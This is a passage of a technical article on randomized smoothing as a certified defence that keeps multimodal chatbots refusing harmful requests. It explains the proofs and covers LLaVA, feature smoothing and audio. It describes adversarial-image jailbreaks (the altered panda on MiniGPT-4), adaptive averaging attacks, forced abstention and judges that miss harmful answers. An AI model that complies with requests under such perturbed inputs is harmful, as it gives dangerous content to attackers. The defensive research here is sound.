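# Can Randomized Smoothing Guarantee That Multimodal Models Refuse Harmful Requests?

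## Refusals, altered images and sound, and the proof behind voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing is a technique for keeping a machine-learning model's answer stable when someone makes small changes to its input. The operator adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the model on each one and takes the most frequent answer. Researchers developed it for image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories, because an attacker can usually change the category with an alteration too small for anyone to notice. Chatbots that accept pictures and recordings have the same weakness, and the stakes are higher. Their developers train them to decline harmful requests, but an attacker can get an answer anyway by attaching a suitably altered picture or recording.

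*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that smoothing can guarantee that such a model keeps refusing. When enough noisy copies of a picture lead to a refusal, a theorem shows that no alteration below a computable size can undo it. Other researchers use noise without a theorem, arguing that it spoils most attacks in practice. Sceptics reply that noise only hides the weakness, because the harmful picture is still close to the harmless one and an attacker who allows for the noise will find it.

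A refusal is a response in which the model declines a harmful request. The base model is the unmodified chatbot, which takes one input and returns one response. The smoothed model runs the base model on many noisy copies of the input and returns the majority label, "refusal" or "not refusal".

### How a picture or a recording reaches a language model

A language model represents text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token as a vector, a list of numbers. To handle pictures, engineers add a second network that converts them into tokens. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of models from Alibaba's Qwen Team in which a vision encoder turns the pixels into a grid of feature vectors. A small two-layer network then compresses each two-by-two block of the grid into one visual token, a vector of the length the language model takes as input. Qwen3-VL also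 adds features from three depths of the encoder to the first three layers of the language model. After that, the language model processes visual tokens and word tokens in the same way.

Models process sound in a similar way, with one extra stage. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), the model first resamples a recording to 16,000 samples a second and computes a spectrogram, a table of how much energy the sound has in each of 128 frequency bands, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. An encoder then shrinks the table until one vector represents about 160 milliseconds of sound, or 2,560 samples. The design in *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) uses the same kind of spectrogram and adds a two-layer adapter after the encoder. It also has a second stream that converts each stretch of sound into one of 6,561 fixed audio tokens. Because of this rounding, the second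 stream's output doesn't vary smoothly with the sound, but the continuous stream's output still does.

Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, reduce all such systems to three operations: encoding each kind of input, fusing the results, and generating the output. The first two, and most of the third, respond smoothly to their inputs. If one pixel gets slightly brighter, the visual token changes a little, and so does the probability that the language model gives to each possible next word. This smoothness matters to an attacker because it means the probability of a compliant answer has a rate of change for each pixel. Together these rates form the gradient, which the software that trains neural networks computes in a single backward pass through the model.

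An attacker can therefore start from a picture on which the model refuses, move every pixel slightly in the direction that makes compliance more likely, trim the total change back to a chosen limit, and repeat. The same procedure works for a recording, with audio samples in place of pixels, because the gradient passes back through the spectrogram to the waveform.

Text has no such slope, because no word lies a hundredth of the way from one word to the next. An attacker who edits a prompt has to search among word swaps instead. There are also far fewer possible texts than pictures. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, compared the two for a model in which a picture of 224 by 224 pixels takes up 32 tokens. The pixels allow about 10^362,507 different pictures, while 32 words from a vocabulary of ten thousand allow 10^128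 different texts.

Computing a gradient requires the model's internal weights, and an attack by someone who has them is called a white-box attack. An attacker without them can query the model and observe its answers, or compute the altered picture on a similar open model and hope it also works on the target. Researchers have studied sound much less than pictures. Of the 65 studies for which Jain and colleagues tabulate experimental details, 58 involve images or video and 9 involve audio.

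Calling a change "small" requires a way to measure it. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change. If an attacker shifts one pixel by 0.3 and another by 0.4, on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1, the ℓ2 norm is 0.5 and the ℓ∞ norm is 0.4. For sound, researchers often give sizes in decibels. The signal-to-noise ratio measures how far the defender's noise is below the speech, and the signal-to-perturbation ratio measures how far the attacker's change is below it. Higher figures mean quieter additions.

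### One picture against many refusals

In what became the standard demonstration, Qi and colleagues computed a picture that made MiniGPT-4, an early open model that accepts images, more likely to produce a set of 66 hateful sentences. They did not optimise the picture for any particular request. They then paired it with 40 harmful instructions from four categories, sampled ten responses to each and read them by hand.

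The single altered picture worked on requests well beyond the sentences used to create it. MiniGPT-4 gave harmful answers to 50.1% of the requests about violence and crime when shown an innocent photograph of a panda, and to 80.0% when shown the altered panda, in which no pixel value changed by more than 16/255. The rate for disinformation rose less, from 48.9% to 58.9%, but reached 91.1% when the researchers removed the limit and let the picture look like anything. They also ran a comparable attack on the text, which used about twelve times as much computation and did less damage in every category. They cautioned that a better search method for text could close the gap.

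MiniGPT-4 was a weak target because, as the panda figures show, it answered half of all crime requests without any attack and so had little refusal left to remove. The result for a version of LLaVA built on LLaMA-2-Chat is more informative, because that model had much stronger safety training. In a separate test of toxic text, a white-box attack raised the share of its outputs with some toxic attribute from 9.2% to 52.3%. Images computed on MiniGPT-4 and transferred to LLaVA raised it only to 17.9%. These models date from 2023, and the percentages don't describe any model in use today, but the two Qwen reports show that the basic route from pixels to words has not changed.

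Qi and colleagues considered certified defences in the same work and were pessimistic for three reasons. The defences seemed to need too much computation for large language models. They also assumed a fixed list of categories, whereas a chatbot writes free text. Finally, an attacker who wants a harmful answer has no need to keep the picture looking innocent, so a guarantee limited to tiny changes may not cover the changes an attacker would make.

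Seferis and colleagues add noise only to the image and keep the text of the request fixed. They answer the second objection by passing every response to a second language model, the judge, which labels it harmful or harmless. (They call the judge an oracle.) The mathematics of smoothing needs only these labels, so any guarantee is about the label that the judge assigns.

### The theorem, step by step

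In this argument, a harmful request has one picture attached, and its words are held fixed. The picture x is a long list of numbers between 0 and 1. The defender makes a noisy copy z by adding to each number an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ, called the noise level. For a recording, x is the list of audio samples, and the rest of the argument is the same.

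Let h(z) be the chance that the base model refuses when given the noisy copy z. If the model always gives the same response to the same input, h(z) is 0 or 1. Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a chatbot might refuse the same noisy picture 90% of the time, in which case h(z) is 0.9. The theorem covers both cases. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, state it for "any deterministic or random function", and Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, prove it directly for any h with values between 0 and 1.

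The refusal probability p is the average of h(z) over all possible noisy copies of x. If p is above one half, the smoothed model's label is "refusal".

Now the attacker adds a change δ to the picture. This does not affect the function h, which depends only on the model, the judge and the words of the request. It only moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies from x to x + δ, leaving the cloud's shape the same. The old and new clouds overlap, and we need to work out how far the average of h can drop when the cloud moves by a given distance.

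For any point z, compare how likely it is under the new cloud with how likely it was under the old one. Dividing one Gaussian density by the other gives

γ(z) = exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) ),

where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 norm of the change and δ·(z − x) measures how far z lies from x in the attacker's direction. The ratio depends on nothing else. Points on the side towards which the attacker pushes become more common, points on the opposite side become rarer, and sideways differences drop out.

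The defender knows the average p but not where in the space the model refuses, so the guarantee has to hold for the worst arrangement of refusals consistent with p. A refusal at z contributes to the average in proportion to the old density before the attack and the new density after it. The average after the attack is therefore lowest when the refusals are placed where the ratio γ(z) is lowest, on the side facing away from the attacker's push. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best way to tell two distributions apart. Because γ depends only on distance along δ, the worst case is a half-space, where the model refuses everywhere on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ and complies everywhere on the other.

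Salman and colleagues give a short argument that no model with the same average p can be worse than the half-space model. Any other such h must refuse at some points on the far side of the boundary, where the half-space model complies, and comply by the same total amount on the near side, where the half-space model refuses. Swapping these refusals and compliances keeps the average under the old cloud at p but lowers the average under the new cloud, because refusals move from points that the attack makes common to points that it makes rare. So h was not the worst case.

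What remains is a calculation in one dimension. Write Φ(a) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a, and Φ⁻¹ for the reverse operation; Φ⁻¹(0.976), for instance, is about 1.98, since 97.6% of the curve lies below 1.98. Measure distance along δ in units of σ. Under the old cloud this distance follows a standard bell curve, so a half-space that holds a share p of the cloud has its boundary at Φ⁻¹(p). The attack moves the centre of the curve ‖δ‖/σ units towards that boundary. The share still on the refusing side is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). Since that was the worst case, every model satisfies

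refusal probability at x + δ ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

The majority label remains "refusal" as long as the right-hand side exceeds one half, and Φ exceeds one half exactly when its argument is positive. That gives the certified radius

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

No change with an ℓ2 norm below R can alter the smoothed model's label. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) generalizes the result from a threshold of one half to an arbitrary threshold τ, with radius σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ)). A defender who wants more than a bare majority after the attack can raise τ, which makes the radius smaller.

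An attack of size 1 can matter even though the noise is much larger overall. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 numbers, and at σ = 0.5 the noise added to them has an ℓ2 norm of about 194. But the noise points in a random direction, so its typical size along any single line is only σ. Only the direction of the attacker's change matters, and a push of size 1 in that direction is two standard deviations. This is also why the formula doesn't include the number of pixels.

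The bound is tight. Cohen and colleagues prove that for any change larger than R, there is a base model with the same p, the half-space model, whose majority flips. A larger guarantee would need extra knowledge about the base model, and nobody has such knowledge in usable form for a network with billions of weights. Real models are not half-spaces, so an actual refusal may well survive changes somewhat larger than R, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

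*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018), published at a security conference in 2019, had obtained the first certificate of this type using differential privacy. This is a standard for releasing statistics from a database so that altering one person's record barely shifts the distribution of the results. The paper treated the picture as the database and its pixels as the records. If the noise makes the output private with respect to the pixels, a small change to the pixels can shift each label's average score only by a bounded amount, so a label with a large enough lead keeps it. Later work kept the method's repeated noisy runs, its averaging and its confidence interval around the average. It was also the first certified defence to work on a large network for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. However,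 its radii were much smaller than necessary. Cohen and colleagues, also in 2019, replaced the privacy argument with the Neyman–Pearson one and obtained the exact radius.

### Counting refusals

The theorem assumes p is known, but nobody can compute it exactly for a real model, because that would require averaging over infinitely many noisy copies. The defender has to estimate p from a finite number of copies, and the estimate can be too high by chance. Cohen and colleagues' procedure therefore never uses the observed share of refusals directly.

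The defender first draws a small batch of noisy copies, 100 in their experiments, to find the most common label. The defender then draws a much larger batch with fresh noise to estimate how often that label appears. Using separate batches prevents the defender from choosing a label because of lucky draws and then counting those same draws as evidence for it. When the only label of interest is "refusal", the label is fixed in advance, so the first batch is unnecessary. The defender uses the count in the second batch to compute a lower bound on p. If the bound is above one half, the procedure returns the label and the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise it abstains, returning neither label nor radius.

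The usual lower bound on p comes from a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. The defender chooses an error rate α, say 0.001, and counts k refusals among n copies. The bound is the value of p at which k or more refusals would occur with probability exactly α. At any smaller p, that probability would be below α, so the defender rules those values out. The calculation uses the exact binomial distribution, which governs repeated coin tosses, so it holds for small samples as well as large ones. It requires the copies to carry independent noise.

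Suppose the noise level is 0.5, the defender runs 1,000 noisy copies, the base model refuses on 990 of them, and α is 0.001. If the true p were 0.976, 990 or more refusals would occur about once in a thousand attempts, so 0.976 is the Clopper–Pearson lower bound. Then Φ⁻¹(0.976) is about 1.98, and R is 0.5 × 1.98, or about 0.99. With 99.9% confidence, no change to the picture with an ℓ2 norm below 0.99 can change the majority vote from refusal. A change of that size is roughly equivalent to switching a single colour value from black to full brightness and leaving every other value alone.

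If the defender had treated the observed 0.99 as the true probability, the radius would have been 1.16. The certified radius is smaller because it uses a lower confidence bound. With 99 refusals in 100 copies, the same observed share, the lower bound would be only 0.911 and the radius about 0.67.

The lower bound on the refusal probability falls as the change to the input grows. If the refusal probability starts at 0.976, it remains at least 0.93 after a change of size 0.25 and at least 0.84 after a change of size 0.5. At size 0.99, the edge of the guaranteed radius, the bound falls to 0.5. A defender who wanted to keep the refusal probability above 0.9 could claim a radius of only 0.35.

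Even a model that refuses every time earns a limited radius, because a finite run of refusals never proves that p equals 1. When all n copies lead to a refusal, the lower bound is α^(1/n). At an error rate of 0.001 and a noise level of 0.5, this sets the following ceilings:

| Noisy copies, all refusals | Lower bound on p | Largest possible R |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.0015 |
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
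| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

Increasing the number of noisy copies from 1,000 to 100,000 increases the radius by about half. Adding more noise would increase the radius in direct proportion, but only if the model still refuses as reliably on noisier pictures.

A deployed system has to do something when the smoothing procedure abstains. With 1,000 copies and α = 0.001, the procedure abstains at 540 refusals because that majority is too close to an even split. The threshold is about 550. For everyday use, Cohen and colleagues have a variant that needs less computation. It returns only the label, without a radius, and abstains when the vote between the top two labels is too close. On ordinary photographs, at a noise level of 0.25, it abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

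They also point out that an attacker can provoke abstention on purpose. A change slightly smaller than R may leave the true refusal probability at, say, 0.51. The certificate is still correct because the majority still favors refusal, but the system will often abstain because a finite vote can't confirm so narrow a majority. The attacker gains nothing if the operator treats an abstention as a refusal, but can bypass the vote if the operator falls back on an ordinary run of the base model.

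### What the attacker may know

Most defences against altered inputs are backed by measurements, not proofs. Researchers attack the defended model and report the attack success rate, the share of attacked harmful requests that it answers. A low rate may mean that no harmful picture is within reach, or that the attack failed to find one. An attack can easily miss one when the defence, for instance through rounding or randomness, makes the gradient (the slope an attacker would follow) flat or erratic. This is called gradient masking. Nirala, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing*, cite it as a main reason for wanting certificates, since many defences that looked strong had only obscured their gradients. Such defences tend to fail against an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. Against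 random noise, the natural adaptive attack is an averaging attack, which optimises the average outcome over the noise.

A valid certificate, by contrast, means that no harmful picture exists within the radius, however hard an attacker searches. The only property of δ that the proof uses is its length. The guarantee therefore holds whether the attacker computed δ from exact gradients, from a million queries, on another model or by guesswork, and with any amount of computing power. It also holds if the attacker knows the weights, the noise level, the judge and the theorem. The defender's evidence is a count of refusals from ordinary forward runs, which don't use gradients, so flat or erratic gradients could not raise the count. Gradient masking therefore cannot explain a valid certificate.

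A certificate is valid only if several conditions hold. The defender must add true Gaussian noise, drawn independently for each copy, to the same numbers in which the radius is measured. The noisy copy can then be processed in any way, because clipping pixel values, resizing, encoding, a safety prompt and the judge's verdict are all part of h, and the proof assumes only that h lies between 0 and 1. The attacker must not be able to predict the noise the system will draw for a live vote, because the confidence statement is about those draws. The error rate α applies to each certificate separately, so at α = 0.001, up to ten of 10,000 certificates may be wrong on average.

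The certificate also covers only the smoothed model. Smoothing doesn't change the base model, so any harmful input that worked on it before still works for anyone who can query it without the vote.

### One noisy pass certifies nothing

Many practical defences add noise to the picture once, run the model once and return the output. They use noise as smoothing does, but have no certificate. At an error rate of 0.001, one refusal in one run supports only the conclusion that p is at least 0.001, so the procedure would abstain. Showing that p is above one half at that error rate takes at least ten runs, all of them refusals.

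Suppose, though, that someone has already counted refusals over 1,000 noisy copies and knows that p is at least 0.976. The theorem then guarantees that, against a change of size 0.5, each single pass still refuses with probability at least 0.84. But every pass draws new noise, and an attacker can send the same picture again. After ten attempts, the chance of at least one harmful answer could be as high as 83%. With the same odds per copy, a vote over 1,000 copies refuses practically every time, because 84% is well above half.

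Qi and colleagues tested a single-pass defence, DiffPure, against their own attack. DiffPure adds noise to a picture and then uses an image-generating model to clean it up, which is meant to remove the attacker's pattern along with the noise. On MiniGPT-4, at the middle of three noise settings, it reduced the share of outputs with some toxic attribute from 53.6% to 37.5%, compared with 34.8% for an innocent picture. They added that a more careful adaptive attack might get past it, and a single pass can't rule that out. The cleaning step can be part of h, so it doesn't prevent a certificate. To obtain one, the defender would have to run the whole sequence on many fresh noisy copies and count the refusals.

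## The view that refusals can be certified when the image is altered

The smoothing theorem requires a label for every response, but a chatbot writes free text. If each distinct text were its own label, the vote would be useless, because two noisy copies of a picture seldom produce exactly the same wording. Seferis and colleagues make the strongest case that this obstacle is superficial. An operator who worries about harm only needs to know whether each answer is harmful, so two labels are enough.

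A judge labels the chatbot's response to each noisy copy of the image as harmful or harmless, and the defender computes the certified radius from the number of harmless responses. The method needs no retraining or access to the chatbot's weights, so it works on any model that accepts images.

"Harmless" is a slightly wider category than "refusal" because it also includes confused, empty or off-topic answers. But Seferis and colleagues consider refusal the most important case. In that case, an attacker sends a harmful request, the model declines, and the operator wants it to keep declining however the attacker alters the image.

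They extend the idea to robot commands and answers to open questions. A model that steers a service robot chooses from a short list of commands, such as closing the gripper, and each command can serve as a label. For open questions, a language model can group answers that mean the same thing and return the largest group. Unlike the harmful-or-harmless version, the grouping version would need Cohen and colleagues' separate first batch, because the groups come from the same noisy copies that the defender then counts.

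### The experiment on LLaVA

Seferis and colleagues tested the method on LLaVA 1.6, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and used Google's Gemma 2, with 9 billion, as the judge. They took the 40 harmful requests that Qi and colleagues wrote for their attack and ran up to 10,000 noisy copies per request, with a noise level of 0.5 and an error rate of 0.001. They report certified radii but not attack success rates, since the theorem already rules out successful attacks within the radius.

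On most requests, the share of harmless answers was close to 1, and the average certified radius was similar to what Cohen and colleagues had obtained for image classifiers. This is not very surprising, because a chatbot can usually detect a request it should decline from the text alone, which the noise doesn't change, whereas a classifier has to recognise what is in a noisy picture.

The method failed on one of the four requests whose results are plotted individually. LLaVA gave harmful answers to most of the noisy copies, so there was no harmless majority to protect. Smoothing can only preserve refusals the model already makes. The defender can at least predict this failure from a handful of copies, before doing the full run.

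A better-trained model should therefore get better certificates, and the only available comparison supports this. Llama 3.2, with 11 billion parameters, gave harmless answers on an even larger share of noisy copies than LLaVA did. Seferis and colleagues attribute this to Llama's stronger safety training. They also repeated the LLaVA test at noise levels of 0.25 and 1.00, and with pictures of illegal or unethical activities matched to the requests. The relation between the number of copies and the radius stayed much the same in these tests.

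### How many copies a certificate needs

Certificates for image classifiers usually use 10,000 to 100,000 noisy copies of each picture. A chatbot has to write a whole answer for each copy, so the same number of copies would take far more computation. Seferis and colleagues found that 100 copies gave about 60% of the average radius they got from 1,000, and about 50% of what they got from 10,000.

They explain this with a sampling law. It starts from the normal approximation to the lower confidence bound, p − z√(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of copies and z is about 3.29 at an error rate of 0.001. A simple formula for Φ⁻¹ then turns the loss in probability into a loss in radius. Keeping only the leading term gives

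R(n) / R(∞) ≈ 1 − 1.64 z/√n,

where R(∞) is the radius that infinitely many copies would earn. By this law, 100 copies forfeit 54% of the ideal radius, 1,000 forfeit 17% and 10,000 forfeit 5%. The factor 1.64 stands in for a quantity that depends on p. Working it out from their formula gives 1.3 at p = 0.95 and 2.5 at p = 0.7, so the law is a rule of thumb.

The law also breaks down where a well-trained model is most likely to be. If every copy gets a harmless answer, the normal approximation puts the lower bound at 1 and the radius at infinity. The exact Clopper–Pearson bound does not have this defect, and the ratios between its ceilings for unanimous votes (0.75, 1.23 and 1.60 at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 copies) come close to the measured ones:

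| Radius from 100 copies, as a share of the radius from | Measured average | Exact bound, unanimous votes | Exact bound, 99% harmless | Sampling law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 copies | about 60% | 61% | 68% | 56% |
| 10,000 copies | about 50% | 47% | 61% | 49% |

The measurements fit unanimous votes much better than votes in which even 1% of answers were harmful. This suggests that the number of copies limited the radius for many requests, and that LLaVA's behaviour would have supported a larger one. The match isn't conclusive, because the averages cover all 40 requests. A request with only a weak harmless majority has a radius of zero at 100 copies and a positive radius at 10,000, which also lowers the ratios.

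A smaller radius matters only if the defender needs a larger one, so Seferis and colleagues also measured the share of requests that reach a given radius, averaged over many radii. With 80 to 100 copies, this average share was about 10% lower than with 1,000 copies and about 15% lower than with 10,000. Under their theory, the losses could have been roughly 22 and 30 percentage points.

The noisy copies don't depend on one another, so the hardware can process many at once, which kept the running time moderate. On four Nvidia A100 processors, up to about 50 copies took 1.6 seconds, hardly longer than a single answer. A hundred copies took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38. At that rate, 10,000 would take more than six minutes. Seferis and colleagues acknowledge that a company serving many customers would benefit less, because other requests already fill its processors. There, 100 copies take nearly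 as much computing as 100 answers.

### When the judge is wrong

The count depends on how accurately the judge classifies answers. Seferis and colleagues say that a strong language model can separate harmful from harmless answers with "near-perfect accuracy", but they report no measured error rate for Gemma 2. Instead they prove that, under an assumption that needs checking, a moderately unreliable judge does not invalidate the guarantee.

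Let p be the true share of harmless answers and q the share that the judge labels harmless. Suppose the judge mislabels every answer with the same probability ε, whether the answer is harmful or not. A harmless label then arises either from a harmless answer judged correctly or from a harmful answer judged wrongly, so

q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε.

Solving for p gives

p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

The defender can put the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on q into this formula to get a lower bound on p. With a bound of 0.90 and an error rate of 5%, the corrected value is 0.94. It is higher because symmetric errors push any majority towards an even split. Seferis and colleagues conclude that a defender who knows only that ε is below one half can skip the correction and use the bound on q, which is conservative.

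That argument depends entirely on symmetry, which there is little reason to expect. A plain refusal is easier to recognise than a harmful answer that is subtle, evasive or hedged with disclaimers. The judge in the experiment also read each answer without the request, so it could miss one that is harmful only in context.

The near-unanimous votes are evidence against a judge with large symmetric errors. If the judge mislabeled harmless and harmful answers at the same rate ε, q could never exceed 1 − ε, and 1,000 harmless labels out of 1,000 would imply an ε below 0.7%. Either the judge is that accurate, or it rarely flags harmless answers and most of its errors are harmful answers labeled harmless.

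Missed harmful answers are dangerous because they can lead to a refusal certificate for a chatbot that complies most of the time. Suppose a judge misses 30% of harmful answers and never flags a harmless one. If only 40% of the chatbot's answers are harmless, the judge labels 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.58 of them harmless. With 1,000 copies, 580 harmless labels would be enough for a certificate with a radius of about 0.04.

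This judge is wrong on 18% of the answers, well under the limit of one half. Applying the symmetric correction with ε = 0.18 would raise the estimate from 0.58 to 0.63, further from the true value of 0.40.

Defenders of certification can reasonably reply that if the judge counts as part of the model, the certificate is exact for the judge's labels and needs no correction or assumption about errors. Researchers can separately study how well those labels track real harm by comparing the judge with human readers.

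A defender who can bound the judge's miss rate can also account for it in the certificate. If the judge misses at most 30% of harmful answers, a harmless-label share above 0.65 guarantees that most answers are actually harmless. The general-threshold version of the theorem, from Delattre and colleagues, then gives a radius of σ(Φ⁻¹(q) − Φ⁻¹(0.65)). For a unanimous vote of 1,000 copies, the radius falls modestly, from 1.23 to 1.04.

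The 30% bound is hard to establish because it has to hold for the answers that altered pictures produce, and an attacker who knows the judge will look for pictures that lead to harmful answers it tends to miss. A miss rate measured on ordinary harmful answers doesn't show that the bound holds for those answers. There is therefore a strong case that the judge's labels can be certified, but whether the guarantee extends to actual harm depends on how well the judge detects harmful answers.

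### Smoothing the features instead of the answer

Running the whole chatbot on every noisy copy of the image takes a lot of compute, most of it for the language model. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) runs only the image encoder on every copy. It then averages the encoder's outputs and passes the average to the language model, which runs once.

The certificate concerns the direction of the feature vector. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Let f(x) be the encoder's feature vector for the clean picture, scaled to length 1. For each noisy copy of the picture, the defender computes the cosine similarity between its features and f(x), then adds 1 and divides by 2 so that the result lies between 0 and 1. The score S is the average of these results over the noise.

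Because the rescaled cosine lies between 0 and 1, it can play the part that the chance of refusal played in the original theorem. The same argument then shows that for any change δ to the picture,

cosine between the averaged features of x + δ and f(x) ≥ 2Φ( Φ⁻¹(S) − ‖δ‖/σ ) − 1.

Suppose the noise level is 0.5 and the noisy features have an average cosine of 0.9 with the clean ones, so that S is 0.95. After a change of size 0.25, the cosine is still at least 0.75. It stays above 0.5 for every change smaller than about 0.49.

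Ordinary encoders do not tolerate noise nearly that well. At σ = 0.5, Xia and colleagues could guarantee a cosine above 0.5 only up to an average radius of 0.10 for CLIP, a widely used encoder, and 0.13 for SigLIP 2, a newer related encoder. They therefore left the encoder unchanged and trained two small networks, one to remove noise from the picture before encoding and one to repair the features afterwards. This raised the average radii to 0.46 for CLIP and 0.51 for SigLIP 2. These figures come from averages over 10,000 noisy copies, apparently without an allowance for sampling error. Including one would lower the figures somewhat.

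Xia and colleagues then attacked the protected encoders directly, using full access to the weights to try to turn the features away from their clean direction. With their stronger attack, changes of ℓ2 size 2 left the cosine above 0.5 on 98% of pictures for CLIP and 97% for SigLIP 2. At size 4 the shares were 58% and 46%, and at size 8 they were 5% and 2%. The encoders thus withstood changes several times larger than the certificates covered, but failed against still larger ones.

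The protection also carried over to complete chatbots. They ran LLaVA 1.5 with eight noisy copies at a noise level of 0.25 and let the attacker alter every pixel value by up to 16/255. The attacker tried to make the model name a wrong class for a photograph or describe a different picture. Under FOA, the strongest of the three attacks on these tasks, smoothing changed the results as follows:

| Task | Correct, unprotected | Correct, smoothed | Attack succeeds, unprotected | Attack succeeds, smoothed |
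|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the class of a photograph | 3.8% | 87.2% | 81.0% | 0.2% |
| Describing a picture | 1% | 65% | 94% | 6% |

When the limit doubled to 32/255, accuracy on photographs fell to 35.2% and the attack succeeded 24.2% of the time. The defence added little time, about 0.36 seconds per picture with eight copies. But these results only measure performance against particular attacks. None of the tasks involves a harmful request, so the results don't show how often the protected model would still refuse.

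The certificate guarantees that the features stay within a certain angle of the clean ones, and a cosine of 0.5 allows an angle of 60 degrees. It doesn't show that the language model still refuses throughout that range either. That depends on how the model responds to features it may never have received before, and nobody has a formula for this response.

Matching pictures with captions shows what is missing. There, the system picks the caption whose vector has the highest cosine with the picture's, so Xia and colleagues can calculate exactly how far the features may turn before another caption wins. If the critical cosine is γ, the certified radius for the system's choice is

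R = σ( Φ⁻¹(S) − Φ⁻¹((1 + γ)/2) ).

The same formula would certify a refusal if someone could prove that the language model refuses for every feature vector with a cosine above some γ. The radius would depend heavily on γ. In the example with S = 0.95 and σ = 0.5, a γ of 0.5 gives the radius of 0.49, a γ of 0.8 gives 0.18, and a γ of 0.9 gives no certificate.

In their own results, certification depends heavily on the margin. On photographs with well-separated classes, SigLIP 2's answer was correct and certified at radius 0.25 for 85.6% of pictures. On captions, where the best candidates are often close together, the figure for the top choice at the same radius was at most 29.2% across the noise levels tried.

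Another limitation is that these tests certify a single vector that summarises the picture, while the language model in a chatbot usually receives a whole grid of visual tokens. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that their prediction certificates "may not directly cover all open-ended MLLM decoding behaviors". Seferis and colleagues generate many complete answers and get a guarantee about the label on the answer. Feature smoothing avoids most of that computation, but its guarantee doesn't extend to the language model's output.

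### Certificates for sound

Researchers had already used a yes-or-no question to certify free text in speech recognition. In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, Olivier and Raj (2021) faced too many possible outputs. With noise 15 dB below the speech, 100 noisy copies of a recording typically produced 100 different transcripts. They therefore asked whether a transcript stays within a chosen number of word errors of a given sentence. If this is true of a share p of noisy copies, with p above one half, it remains true of most noisy copies after any change to the recording smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p). The judge similarly reduces free text to a yes-or-no question when it decides whether an answer is harmful.

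Olivier and Raj never put this certificate into practice because it needed thousands of runs per recording, too many for their system. They called practical certification an open problem. They instead tested a word-by-word vote over 16 noisy copies of each recording, which offers no proof. Against an attack that averaged its gradients over the noise, the vote still raised the level of the change needed to plant a chosen sentence from 27 dB below the speech, without a defence, to 8 dB below it.

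Sound classifiers have a small fixed set of labels, so ordinary certificates apply to them. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (Park, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) certified one network that recognises spoken keywords in one-second clips and another that recognises environmental sounds in five-second clips. With 10,000 noisy copies per clip, the keyword network was correct with a positive radius on about 92% of clips, and the other on 66% to 69%. In every setting the median radius was 3.2 times the noise level, which is the largest radius that 10,000 copies can certify, even when they all get the same label. As with LLaVA, the number of copies limited the typical radius.

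These radii cover only very small changes to the audio. At the highest noise level tested, the median certified change was 66 dB below the signal for keywords, or about one two-thousandth of its size, and 73 dB below for environmental sounds. The radius was the same in both cases, but the five-second environmental clips contain five times as many samples as the keyword clips, so their total ℓ2 norm is larger and the same radius is a smaller fraction of it. With the same noise, the certified change is therefore quieter relative to the signal in longer recordings. For a ten-second spoken request at the same loudness and noise level, the largest change that could be certified would be about 76 dB below the speech.

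With audio, it is also easy to certify robustness to the wrong kind of change. For environmental sounds at the highest noise level, Park and colleagues certified 65.5% of clips by adding noise to the waveform and 68.4% by adding it to the spectrogram computed from the waveform. The second figure covers changes to the spectrogram, but an attacker who plays or uploads a sound changes the waveform. A radius for one does not translate directly into a radius for the other.

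Other researchers have applied noise to systems that recognise who is speaking. *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on State-of-the-art Speaker Recognition Systems* (2021) found that Gaussian smoothing also worked well in practice against changes limited in ℓ∞, although the proof covers only changes limited in ℓ2. Park and colleagues cite a later certificate for speaker recognition by Korzh and colleagues (2025).

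None of this work certifies that a model refuses a spoken harmful request. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the defences proposed for chatbots that accept audio, including filters, safety training, changes to the model's internal states and added Gaussian noise, but mentions no certificate for any of them.

Nothing in the theorem prevents a defender from treating the waveform exactly as Seferis and colleagues treated pictures. The thousands of runs that were impractical for Olivier and Raj are also less of an obstacle if LLaVA can answer 1,000 copies in 38 seconds.

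Noise added to a picture leaves a typed request intact, but noise added to a recording of a spoken request alters the request itself, and the chatbot may no longer understand it. The judge would label a confused reply harmless, and enough confused replies would produce a certificate. Anyone who certifies refusals of spoken requests will need to report how many of the harmless replies were refusals and how many were failures to understand the request.

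## Certifying a safety filter when image and text are altered together

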